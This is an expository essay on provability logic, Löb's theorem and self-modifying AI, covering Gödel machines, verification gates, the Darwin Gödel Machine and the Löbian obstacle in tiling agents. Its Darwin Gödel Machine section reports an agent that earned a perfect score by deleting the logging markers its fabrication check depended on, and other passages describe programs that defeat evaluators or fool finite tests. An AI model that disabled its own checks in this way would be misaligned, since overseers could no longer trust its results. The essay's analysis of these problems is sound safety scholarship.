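For some formulas φ(x), PA proves that it can prove φ(n) for every number n, but it does not prove ∀x φ(x). The uniform reflection schema includes ∀x(□φ(ẋ) → φ(x)), so adding the schema to PA makes ∀x φ(x) provable.

The schema for single statements is not enough. It contains □φ(5) → φ(5), but PA already proves φ(5). Its other entries don't help either. If PA proves a sentence ψ, it also proves □ψ → ψ. If PA does not prove ψ, then □ψ → ψ follows from the true statement that no number codes a proof of ψ. Kirby and Paris's result still holds if we add to PA every true statement of the form "no number has property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P.

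### A calculus for provability

Many questions about □ don't depend on the details of arithmetic. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), deals with these. Its formulas contain letters for sentences, the ordinary connectives and □, but no variables for numbers. Its axioms are the tautologies, condition P2, and Löb's theorem in the form

□(□A → A) → □A

Its rules are modus ponens and a version of P1, which allows us to infer □A once we have proved A. P3 follows from these. Gödel's second theorem takes only a few lines:

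1. ¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → ⊥) is a tautology.
2. □¬□⊥ → □(□⊥ → ⊥) follows by P1 and P2.
3. □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ is a case of the Löb axiom.
4. □¬□⊥ → □⊥ follows from lines 2 and 3.

Read as a statement about PA, line 4 is "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", and PA proves it.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if PA proves every sentence made by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic, so GL leaves out no general law. Arbital's *Provability logic* points out that GL is still decidable, unlike PA, so a program can settle any question written in GL's language. If GL does not prove a formula, PA fails to prove at least one of the corresponding sentences, but this does not tell us which one. GL's language also cannot express statements about Goodstein sequences, because it has no "for all numbers", and provability logic with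 such quantifiers is undecidable.

GL can also remove self-reference. According to the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic*, if a sentence is equivalent to some formula about itself and mentions itself only inside □, an algorithm can find an equivalent formula without self-reference, which is unique up to equivalence. Gödel's sentence, "this is not provable", is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. A sentence equivalent to "the negation of this is provable" is equivalent to □⊥. The sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem, "if this is provable, then φ", is equivalent to □φ → φ, the instance of the soundness schema that the theorem is about.

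### Do the theorems show that minds are not machines?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended similar claims. If they are right, no computer could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being (*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

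The argument runs as follows. Suppose that my mind is a machine. Then a program can list all the mathematical statements I accept, and their consequences form a theory T. T has a Gödel sentence G, which it does not prove. But I can see that G is true, so I accept a statement that is not in T. This contradicts the assumption that T contains everything I accept.

The mistake is in "I can see that G is true". Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* T is consistent, G is true. T proves this too, as we saw, so I have no advantage over the machine. To conclude that G is true, I would have to know that T is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas published his version of the argument. People are not very good at judging whether a system is consistent. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to Church's own system of logic, which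 Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved inconsistent.

Knowing that a theory such as PA is consistent does not save Lucas's argument, because we can program a machine to use PA₁, which proves PA's Gödel sentence. Lucas needs a theory that contains *all* of a person's mathematical beliefs. The person would have to know that this theory is consistent and, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, that it matches their own beliefs, and nobody is in a position to know that.

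Raatikainen lists Gödel and Turing among the many who found this kind of argument flawed. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. He claimed only that either the mind surpasses every machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that human beings can never solve. He rejected the second possibility on philosophical grounds. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person may well be a Turing machine, but if so, cannot find out which one.

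### Can a machine know its own code?

Gödel's theorems do not forbid a machine from knowing its own code, though Benacerraf's conclusion can be misread to mean that they do. By the recursion theorem, a program can always obtain its own text. But a machine might have its text without knowing that this text generates all of its knowledge.

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, studies this stronger kind of self-knowledge. He identifies a machine with the list of sentences it would print if we asked it for everything it knows. The sentences are in the language of PA with an added operator K, for "I know that". The machine knows the axioms of PA and some basic logic, and it knows nothing false. Alexander then considers two further properties, where W_e is the set of numbers that program number e lists:

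- The machine knows that it is truthful: K(K(φ) → φ) for every φ.
- The machine knows its own code: for some fixed e, K(K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e) for every φ.

William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no such machine can have both properties. Alexander's short proof uses a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to "φ is not in W_e". If a machine had both properties, it could reason that it knows φ if and only if φ is false. If φ were false, the machine would know φ, and φ would be true because everything the machine knows is true. Therefore φ is true. The machine knows every premise of this argument, so it also knows φ. But then φ is in W_e and therefore false, which is a contradiction.

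Löb's theorem explains why a machine's knowledge of its own code conflicts with its knowledge that it is truthful. A machine that knows its code is program e can replace K(φ) with the arithmetical statement that e lists φ, which behaves like a provability predicate. Knowing that it is truthful then amounts to proving every instance of its own soundness schema, which the theorem shows no consistent machine of this kind can do.

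A truthful machine, meaning one that knows nothing false, can know its own code without knowing that it is truthful, or the reverse. To build the first kind, Alexander writes a theory for each number e that includes the axiom "I know exactly what program e lists". A second program lists the theory's consequences, and by the recursion theorem the two programs produce the same list for some e. The axiom is true for this e, and the resulting machine is truthful and knows its exact code, but doesn't know that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that a truthful machine can instead know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, without knowing which. Benacerraf suggested something similar about himself.

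*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) also reports results about several machines that know things about one another. If the machines are ranked with no infinite descending chain, as the ordinals are, then each machine can know the exact code of every machine, including itself, and know that all the machines ranked below it are truthful. If the ranking has an infinite descending chain, this is impossible for machines that also know some elementary facts about ordinals.

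## Accepting a change to one's own code only with a proof

A program that can obtain its own text and prove theorems about programs could be designed to change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out such a design in detail in *Gödel Machines*.

### The Gödel machine

The machine is a computer that runs a single program, p, for a lifetime of T steps. One part of p deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. The environment sends rewards, which are numbers, and the machine's utility at time t is the total reward it can expect from then on:

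u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)], given s and Env

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, and E is the expected value. Schmidhuber also allows other utility functions, such as worst-case reward, if the machine's formal language can express them.

Before the machine can prove anything about its own prospects, it needs axioms about itself and its surroundings:

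- Hardware axioms describe how each step changes the memory. One of them might be that a certain counter goes up by 1 unless a certain bit calls for a jump.
- Reward axioms fix what inputs are worth and what computation costs. For example, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can react to the machine's outputs. They can be as weak as "the environment follows some computable probability distribution".
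- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at the first step, including p.
- Utility axioms define u.
- The rest are standard axioms for arithmetic, probability and the manipulation of text.

p contains axioms that describe p itself. This is no more circular than a quine, because p only needs a way to reconstruct its own text.

The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as copying in an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot add an invalid step. Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds what it finds as a theorem, such as "at step 7,775,555 these four bits were 1001", since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

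To divide its time, the searcher gives each proof-writing program w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, each program with P(w) ≥ 1/2ⁱ runs for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/8 gets 1 step in phase 3, 2 steps in phase 4, and 4 steps in phase 5. If w needs f steps to find a proof, the search takes at most about f/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is, but it grows exponentially with the length of w and can be enormous.

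The searcher also writes a candidate program, switchprog, that would rewrite p. One bit, switchbit, determines whether switchprog runs. The machine rewrites itself when it has proved a theorem of the form

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

The theorem is that running switchprog at time t₁ leads to more expected reward than leaving p unchanged. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits, and hands control to switchprog, which can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function. The machine can therefore adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one.

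The machine can prove the inequality without calculating either side. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some subroutine is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the environment gives a reward for every press of a lever, but the initial program starts with a long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it is better to stop the set-up and start pressing. The machine might even delete its proof searcher, which only takes time away from pressing the lever.

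### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that running switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. If switchbit stays at 0, p keeps searching and may find other rewrites later, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of everything p would go on to find. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

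The last step assumes that the machine cannot prove false inequalities. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not enough. For example, a machine with no fixed lifetime might be in an environment that rewards it for finding a contradiction in PA, and this reward might outweigh everything else the machine could get, no matter when it arrives. If the machine's axioms are consistent but include □⊥, it can prove that a search for a contradiction will succeed, and so that it should drop everything else and search. It would then search forever. The theorem needs axioms that are *sound*, at least for inequalities of this form, so the axioms about hardware and environment must be true of the actual computer and world.

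"Globally optimal" is also relative to one alternative, which is what p would otherwise have done. If p's searcher is very slow, a mediocre rewrite can easily be better than waiting. To work out the value of waiting, the machine has to evaluate rewrites that p would later accept because of proofs in the same theory, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

### Improvements the machine has to ignore

Since only a proof can trigger a rewrite, the machine misses every improvement that its axioms are too weak to prove or that it doesn't have time to prove. Suppose the prize in the example were instead for finding a contradiction in the machine's own axioms, and p spent half its time looking for one. If the axioms are sound, dropping this search would be an improvement, because there is no contradiction to find. But proving this would amount to proving that the axioms are consistent, which the machine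 can't do from those axioms by Gödel's second theorem, so it keeps searching.

Schmidhuber is not worried that a Gödel machine must pass up useful rewrites it cannot prove useful. He argues that humans cannot do much about such rewrites either. This seems too quick, since engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked when somebody tried them. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm let a program modify itself without a proof, and from time to time it undid modifications that had not been followed by faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the older algorithm could keep a change that nobody could prove was an improvement.

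### Rice's theorem for safe successors

One might hope to replace the open-ended search for proofs with a checker that always answers correctly whether a successor is safe. Rice's theorem rules this out, as we saw with a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite. But the checker also fails on successors that never consult it. Call a successor safe if it never opens a certain valve while the pressure is above the limit, and let U be some unsafe program. Now take any program M and any input w, and write the following successor N:

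Run M on w without touching the valves. If M halts, behave like U.

N is unsafe if M halts on w and safe otherwise, because then it never touches a valve. A checker that was right about every such N would therefore let us determine whether any given program halts. No program can do that, because we could use it to write another program that checks whether it will itself halt and then does the opposite.

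The theorem is about a checker that works for *all* successors. For any single successor, either "print 'safe'" or "print 'unsafe'" is a program that gives the right answer, but it is hard to know which. If the successor is unsafe, we can find out by simulating it in one situation after another until it opens the valve at the wrong time. If it is safe and there are infinitely many situations, simulation cannot show this, and we need a general argument such as a proof by induction.

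### Candidates that consult the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to systems in which one component proposes changes and an automatic gate accepts or rejects them. The gate might be a set of tests or a second model that reviews code. Let J(p) be the true quality of an agent p, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V takes the current agent p and a candidate q, and always returns either 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). V is sound if it accepts only improvements, meaning candidates with J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every improvement.

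No gate is both sound and complete, even if J(p) is 1 when p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. As before, some candidate q can run V on itself, then output 0 if V accepts it and 1 if V rejects it. V is wrong about q either way. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but compare q, which is good if rejected and bad if accepted, to AI systems that exploit their evaluators.

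The paper's second theorem covers an easier task. The searcher only has to return one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every candidate, and it can read the code of the program that generates the list. This is still impossible in general. The proof uses a list with one serious candidate followed by infinitely many copies of the current agent. The candidate runs the searcher, then outputs 0 if the searcher chose it and 1 if not.

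Randomness does not help if the gate has to be right at least two thirds of the time on every question, because an ordinary program could try all possible coin flips and take the majority answer. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but it still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human.

They also do not apply if the score counts only outputs within T steps and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each with a time limit. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the scores. The candidate q can no longer defeat the gate, because q would have to run the whole gate within T steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

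A gate that is always right about the limited score can still approve a long series of updates that lower the true score. Moser and colleagues give an example in which every update does this while raising the limited score. An agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any in time, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. This decline requires neither self-reference nor an adversary. A test with a longer time limit would reveal it, so they recommend running one occasionally.

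Some gates, like the Gödel machine's, accept a change only with a proof. Moser and colleagues point out that such a gate is sound if its proof system is, but that it misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every pair the gate would accept, but no program can list every pair with J(q) > J(p), because this requires that p never outputs 1, which we cannot confirm by running p.

With the simple score, the gate misses an improvement only when it cannot prove that the current agent p outputs 0. If it can prove this, the record of a run in which the successor q outputs 1 completes the proof that q is better. Safety is harder to prove, because no record of a run can show that the successor never opens the valve at the wrong time.

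### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether we can know in advance that a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. Let Φ be a computable rule that takes the text of a program to the text of its next version. His theorem makes these assumptions:

- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, and not on how it is written.
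- A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its next version.
- Some safe program has an unsafe next version.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status, meaning that the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether Φ preserves a program's status depends only on what the program does, and Φ preserves the status of the silent program but not that of the program in the last assumption.

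Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know a system is safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. He also concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he considers such systems too narrow to count as general intelligence.

Neither conclusion follows. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output on every input, and Φ produces a program that gives an output on no input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we can correctly answer that its status will change. The theorem holds for this example only because we cannot always tell whether the *current* program is safe.

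A system also does not have to stop changing to remain safe. Call a program safe if it outputs 0 on input 0. Let Φ replace a program's output on input 0 with the sum of its outputs on inputs 0 and 1, keep its output on input 1, and raise every other output by 1. This rule satisfies all the assumptions. A program that outputs 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 1 is safe, but its next version outputs 1 on input 0 and so is unsafe. Now take a program that starts by outputting 0 on every input. By induction, its outputs on inputs 0 and 1 stay 0, so it remains safe forever even though its other outputs change at every step.

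Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI system supervise another doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general system would also have to be general and self-modifying. But a proof checker can be a small program that never changes, and it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself.

Another of his theorems shows that a program can always fool a verifier that checks its behavior on only finitely many inputs at each stage. The program can behave well on those inputs and badly on the rest. Tests have this weakness, but a proof about a program's code can cover every input at once.

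### Programs built to be provable

The undecidability theorems apply to procedures that must handle every program. A designer can choose to write only programs that are easy to prove things about, and engineers have done this for demanding software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) reports a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system meets its specification. Rice's theorem did not rule this out, because the team designed the program with the proof in mind. CakeML, the subject of Ramana Kumar's thesis *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016), is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program, and its developers have used it to compile itself.

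A self-modifying program could likewise consider only the kinds of successors it knows how to prove safe. It would miss some good ones, but it wouldn't have to accept any without a proof.

Schmidhuber anticipated the objection that, by Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements would be provable. He replied that computer scientists regularly prove nontrivial results about algorithms, and that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime meets only finitely many events.

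A reply based on finiteness alone is weaker. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues propose restricting AI systems to finite machines that are certain to halt, so that one could, in principle, check every case. Gumbau Mezquita responds by citing a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which shows that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. So even if we can check any one finite machine, no method settles every safety question about all of them.

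This response has the same limitation as Rice's theorem, since a designer needs a proof only for the machines that somebody will run. The bigger problem is that there are far too many cases to check one by one. A memory of just 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The seL4 team instead used the structure of their kernel to prove things about all its states together.

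Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem on self-modification may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though he thinks this would make the system less able to improve. Moser and colleagues also list restricted "update languages" among the ways to avoid their theorems' limits. So the disagreement is largely about how much a system has to give up to remain provable. At present, agents built around a language model would seem to have to give up a lot. The ordinary code around the model may be simple enough to verify, but nobody has axioms from which to derive how the model will respond to a new tool or a reworded instruction.

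### Tests in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement for proof for this reason. It points out that an extra tool can confuse the model in a coding agent, even when the tool seems certain to help. The system instead makes a change and then tests the result.

It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and a small amount of Python code with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

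1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The system has a model read the logs of the parent's test results and suggest a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

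The language model itself never changes, and neither does the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. One run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, took about two weeks. The scores of the first agent and the best later agent were:

| Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
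| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Polyglot is a set of problems in several programming languages. The best agent did noticeably worse on the full set than on the 50 tasks the system had used to select it, as one would expect if part of its lead was luck or a good fit to those tasks. But most of the improvement remained, and some of it carried over to other models and to the other benchmark.

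The run also illustrates why proof would be difficult here. Two of the agents received much the same suggestion, to let the editing tool change part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. One added new options to the old command and scored 23.3%, while the other replaced the command and scored 40.5%. It is hard to imagine axioms from which anyone could have predicted this difference.

Zhang and colleagues also report a change that raised a score without accomplishing the task. The model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out results of tests it had never run, and in a separate experiment they had the system try to fix this. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could earn up to 2 points for avoiding such fabrications and actually using its tools.

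One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented results from the model's output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, so the test had nothing left to detect. The agents could not see the checking functions. This kind of cheating was more common when Zhang and colleagues left those functions visible.

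Requiring a proof would not necessarily have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the score in this experiment, the machine could remove the markers as soon as it proved that doing so raises the score. The proof would be correct, but a correct proof that a change has the stated property does not show that the property was well chosen.

The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, also has problems. Zhang and colleagues used it because human reviewers had selected its tasks as solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks, out of about 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*; Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The audit also found that leading models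 had seen some of the problems in training. Memorised answers probably don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, since the same model powered the agent before and after. The faulty tests are a more basic problem for the method, because the system has no other evidence about whether a change was good.

Later systems still use tests but allow more of the system to be changed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit its own self-modification procedure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, rather than by the agent's own score.

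### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring proof again, but of a more modest claim. Her scheme has a system that can change, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that accepts a change only if it comes with the right evidence. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model. Only the gate has to be reliable, and it can be a small program that checks proofs.

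Her main example is a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below it, and a program at the bottom can change the rules by which the interpreter above runs it. The gate accepts a change only with a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that the new rules are a conservative extension of the old ones, which roughly means that whatever worked before must still give the same result.

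In this language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. One proposed change lets a number act as multiplication by that number, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. Since (+ 1 2) still gives 3, the change has a proof, and the gate accepts it. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. Since (+ 1 2) would then give 6, no proof exists, and the gate rejects it. If every accepted change is a conservative extension, so is any sequence of them, and the guarantee does not weaken over many rounds, unlike in the example with ten tasks.

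A Gödel machine has to prove that a change is *better*, which depends on everything that might happen over the rest of its lifetime. Amin's gate requires only a proof that the change breaks nothing. A developer could combine such a gate with tests of whether a change is useful. But a gate that preserves every old result would also block corrections to wrong ones.

Proofs of this kind have taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4 covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took around 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. Amin argues for trying again now partly because language models can write proofs as well as propose changes. This could reduce the work considerably, because most of it lies in finding a proof, while checking one is fast and mechanical. A model can fail many times without doing harm, since the checker rejects every wrong attempt. In terms of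 Schmidhuber's searcher, a good model assigns a useful proof a much higher probability than a rule that favours short programs does, and the search time shrinks accordingly. Amin gives no figures, so how much work this would save is an open question.

Making proofs easier to produce does not help with deciding what to prove, or with improvements that have no proof in the gate's theory. Someone still has to write the policy and notice if it omits something important, since a model can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

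In Amin's tower, the gate's policy can change too, but only through another gate one level up. If the new policy would accept changes based on proofs, the upper gate has to approve in advance every change those proofs might allow. When both gates use the same theory, this means assuming that whatever the theory proves is true, and by Löb's theorem a consistent theory cannot prove this about itself.

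## Trusting a successor that reasons as the agent does

Löb's theorem causes trouble for agents far simpler than a Gödel machine. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an agent that considers building a second agent with the same goal, theory and rule for acting. The second agent should be as trustworthy as the first, since it reasons in the same way, but the first agent cannot prove that building it is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

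The word "tiling" in their title compares a series of such agents to identical tiles on a floor. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a later description of this research, a set of properties tiles if having them guarantees that an agent will keep them when it modifies itself. In the 2013 model, these properties are the agent's goal and its way of deciding what to do.

### A goal, a default and a rule

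The agent lives in a deterministic world whose laws and starting state it knows. Its goal, G, has no degrees, so the agent either achieves it or doesn't. There is also a default outcome, D, in which nothing important happens. Call an action safe if it leads to D or G. With ∨ for "or", this becomes

Safe(a) = a → (D ∨ G)

where the a on the right means "the action a takes place". The agent performs an action only after finding a proof in its theory T that the action is safe.

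In one example, the goal is for two registers, slots in a computer's memory that hold one number each, to contain numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Let D be the outcome in which both registers stay empty. An agent that thinks of 2 and 6 can easily prove that writing them is safe, because 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum, but their product is 15, so no sound theory proves that writing them is safe.

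The default outcome matters when the agent delegates. An agent usually can't tell in advance whether its successor will find a proof, so it can't prove that the successor will achieve G. It may still be able to prove that the successor will do no harm if it finds no proof. This makes the rule quite weak, because a successor that never does anything also satisfies it.

Yudkowsky required proofs, even for two numbers, because he had long series of changes in mind. When announcing the paper, he wrote that self-modifications should not each add a separate risk of catastrophe. If every change carried an independent risk of one in a million, an agent would have about a 37% chance of getting through a million changes, and practically no chance of getting through a billion. Risk doesn't accumulate this way with proofs, because the billionth theorem is as certain as the first if the axioms are true.

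One commenter replied that the risks only have to fall fast enough. If the first change has a risk of 1%, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2%. This is correct, but one still needs a reason to expect each change to be so much safer than the last. Another commenter asked how independent risks could be expected to fall like this.

### Deep Blue's programmers

An agent that can find 2 and 6 by itself does not need a successor. Delegating is more useful when the successor is better than the agent at finding actions, but then the agent cannot know what the successor will do.

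The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. But they had good reason to believe that it would try to win, and that it would do so effectively. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* attributes this belief to their understanding of how the program searched through possible continuations of the game.

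Under the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. An agent that insisted on predicting them could never build a successor that makes better choices than the agent can foresee, though it could still build one that is useful in other ways, such as by making the same choices faster or in a place the agent can't reach.

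In the formal model, the principle allows the agent's proof to refer to the successor's actions only through the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". The proof can contain "for every action b, if the successor performs b, then b is safe", but it can't rely on "the successor will write 2 and 6".

Deep Blue's programmers relied on informal reasoning and a lot of testing rather than a proof. In the model, an agent must achieve the same result with certainty.

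The principle also applies to an agent that never builds anything and refuses to modify itself, because it still has to judge reasoning it has not yet done. Arbital gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player would not do so if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing the game, but it can't know in advance what those thoughts will be.

### The parent's argument

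Call the first agent the parent. It uses the theory T, and the successor uses a theory T′, which may be the same. Let □′ stand for provability in T′. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor performs an action b only if it has found a proof in T′ that b is safe. So if the successor performs b, then □′Safe(b).
2. If T′ proves that b is safe, then b is safe: □′Safe(b) → Safe(b).
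3. Therefore, every action the successor performs leads to D or G.
4. If the successor performs no action, the outcome is D.
5. Therefore, building the successor leads to D or G, so building it is safe.

The parent can establish lines 1 and 4 by studying the successor's design. It might verify, for example, that the only code that can write to the registers checks a proof first. This is ordinary program verification, and although it may be laborious, Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

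Line 2 is the step from "the successor proved the act safe" to "the act is safe". It is a claim about T′, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the successor is ever built, so studying the successor's code does not help establish it. Since the parent doesn't know which actions the successor will choose, it needs line 2 for all of them. That requires the soundness schema for T′, or at least the part that concerns safety.

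Suppose the successor uses the parent's own theory, so T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T already proves Safe(b). The parent can therefore trust the successor's judgement that b is safe only if T can prove this without appealing to the successor. Some possible actions are unsafe, and for these a sound T never proves line 2. The argument therefore fails, and the parent does not build the successor.

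This happens even with the two registers. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that the successor won't write 3 and 5. The successor would write them only if it found a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12. But T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so such a proof would make T inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists therefore amounts to showing that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot do that unless it is inconsistent.

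In the register example, the successor could easily avoid the problem by adding and multiplying the two numbers just before writing them, and stopping if the results are not 8 and 12. T can prove that this test works because the test calculates with the numbers and doesn't rely on a proof about them. But there is no comparable test for a goal like "the pressure in the plant never exceeds the limit", so the successor has to rely on a general proof, and the parent has to trust that proof.

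If T is sound, the successor does no harm, and anyone who accepts that T is sound can conclude this from lines 1 to 5. The parent can't draw this conclusion, even though it uses T for all its reasoning and acts on every safety proof it finds.

### Why every chain of successors ends

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes trust in one's successors as necessary because an agent that naively models their decisions can rule out bad ones only if the successors are in some sense less intelligent than the agent. In the 2013 model, "less intelligent" means using a weaker theory.

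A parent can prove line 2 if its theory contains the soundness schema for its successor's theory. A parent that uses PA₁, which is PA plus the soundness schema for PA, can approve a successor that uses PA, but that successor can't approve another one that uses PA. A programmer who wants a chain of five successors ending with PA can start with a parent that uses PA₅. The first successor then uses PA₄, the next PA₃, and so on. The chain might continue a little further, because PA can prove the soundness of certain fragments of itself, but the theories would keep getting weaker.

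Starting with an infinite ordinal doesn't solve the problem. A parent that uses PA_ω, which includes all the finite steps, can approve a successor that uses PA₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. It could choose a larger number, but the number must be finite, and each later successor must use a smaller one. A chain that starts from a higher ordinal also ends, because one can step down from an ordinal only finitely many times. Programmers can therefore make the chain as long as they like, but they can't make it endless.

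With each step down, the agents can also prove less. Suppose that a valve closes when a Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and that the starting number will only become known later. An agent that uses PA₁, with the form of the schema that covers all numbers at once, can prove that the valve will close whatever the number is, but its successor, which uses PA, can't. So even if the successor is faster and has better hardware, it can't approve some plans that its parent could.

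The same decline reappears when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the successor sensors. The successor then acts on readings its parent has never seen. The parent could prove that the successor is safe for every possible combination of readings, but 30 on/off sensors have more than a billion combinations. It would be better to prove once that the successor believes only true readings, and that adding true readings to a trustworthy theory does no harm.

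To express this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used ZF, a standard set theory that can define when a sentence is true in a given structure. But a parent whose successor reasons in ZF has to believe that ZF has a model, which ZF cannot prove if it is consistent. The parent therefore needs ZF plus this belief, its own parent needs a still stronger theory, and so on. Sensors complicate the parent's proof, but each successor's theory must still be weaker than its parent's.

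### Could the parent check the proofs itself?

PA can verify any particular proof given the proof's code, so the successor could send each proof to the parent, which would check it and then carry out the action.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent with two components, one that searches for proofs and another that checks them. The searching component does not have to be trusted. Amin's gate is divided in the same way, and the division works well in logic.

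But this arrangement doesn't replace the parent, which still has to approve every action, and nothing can ever improve the checker. It also doesn't help the parent decide whether to build the successor, because the proofs the parent would have to check don't exist yet. If the parent instead puts a copy of its checker into the successor, it has to prove that every action the copy approves will be safe, which is line 2 again.

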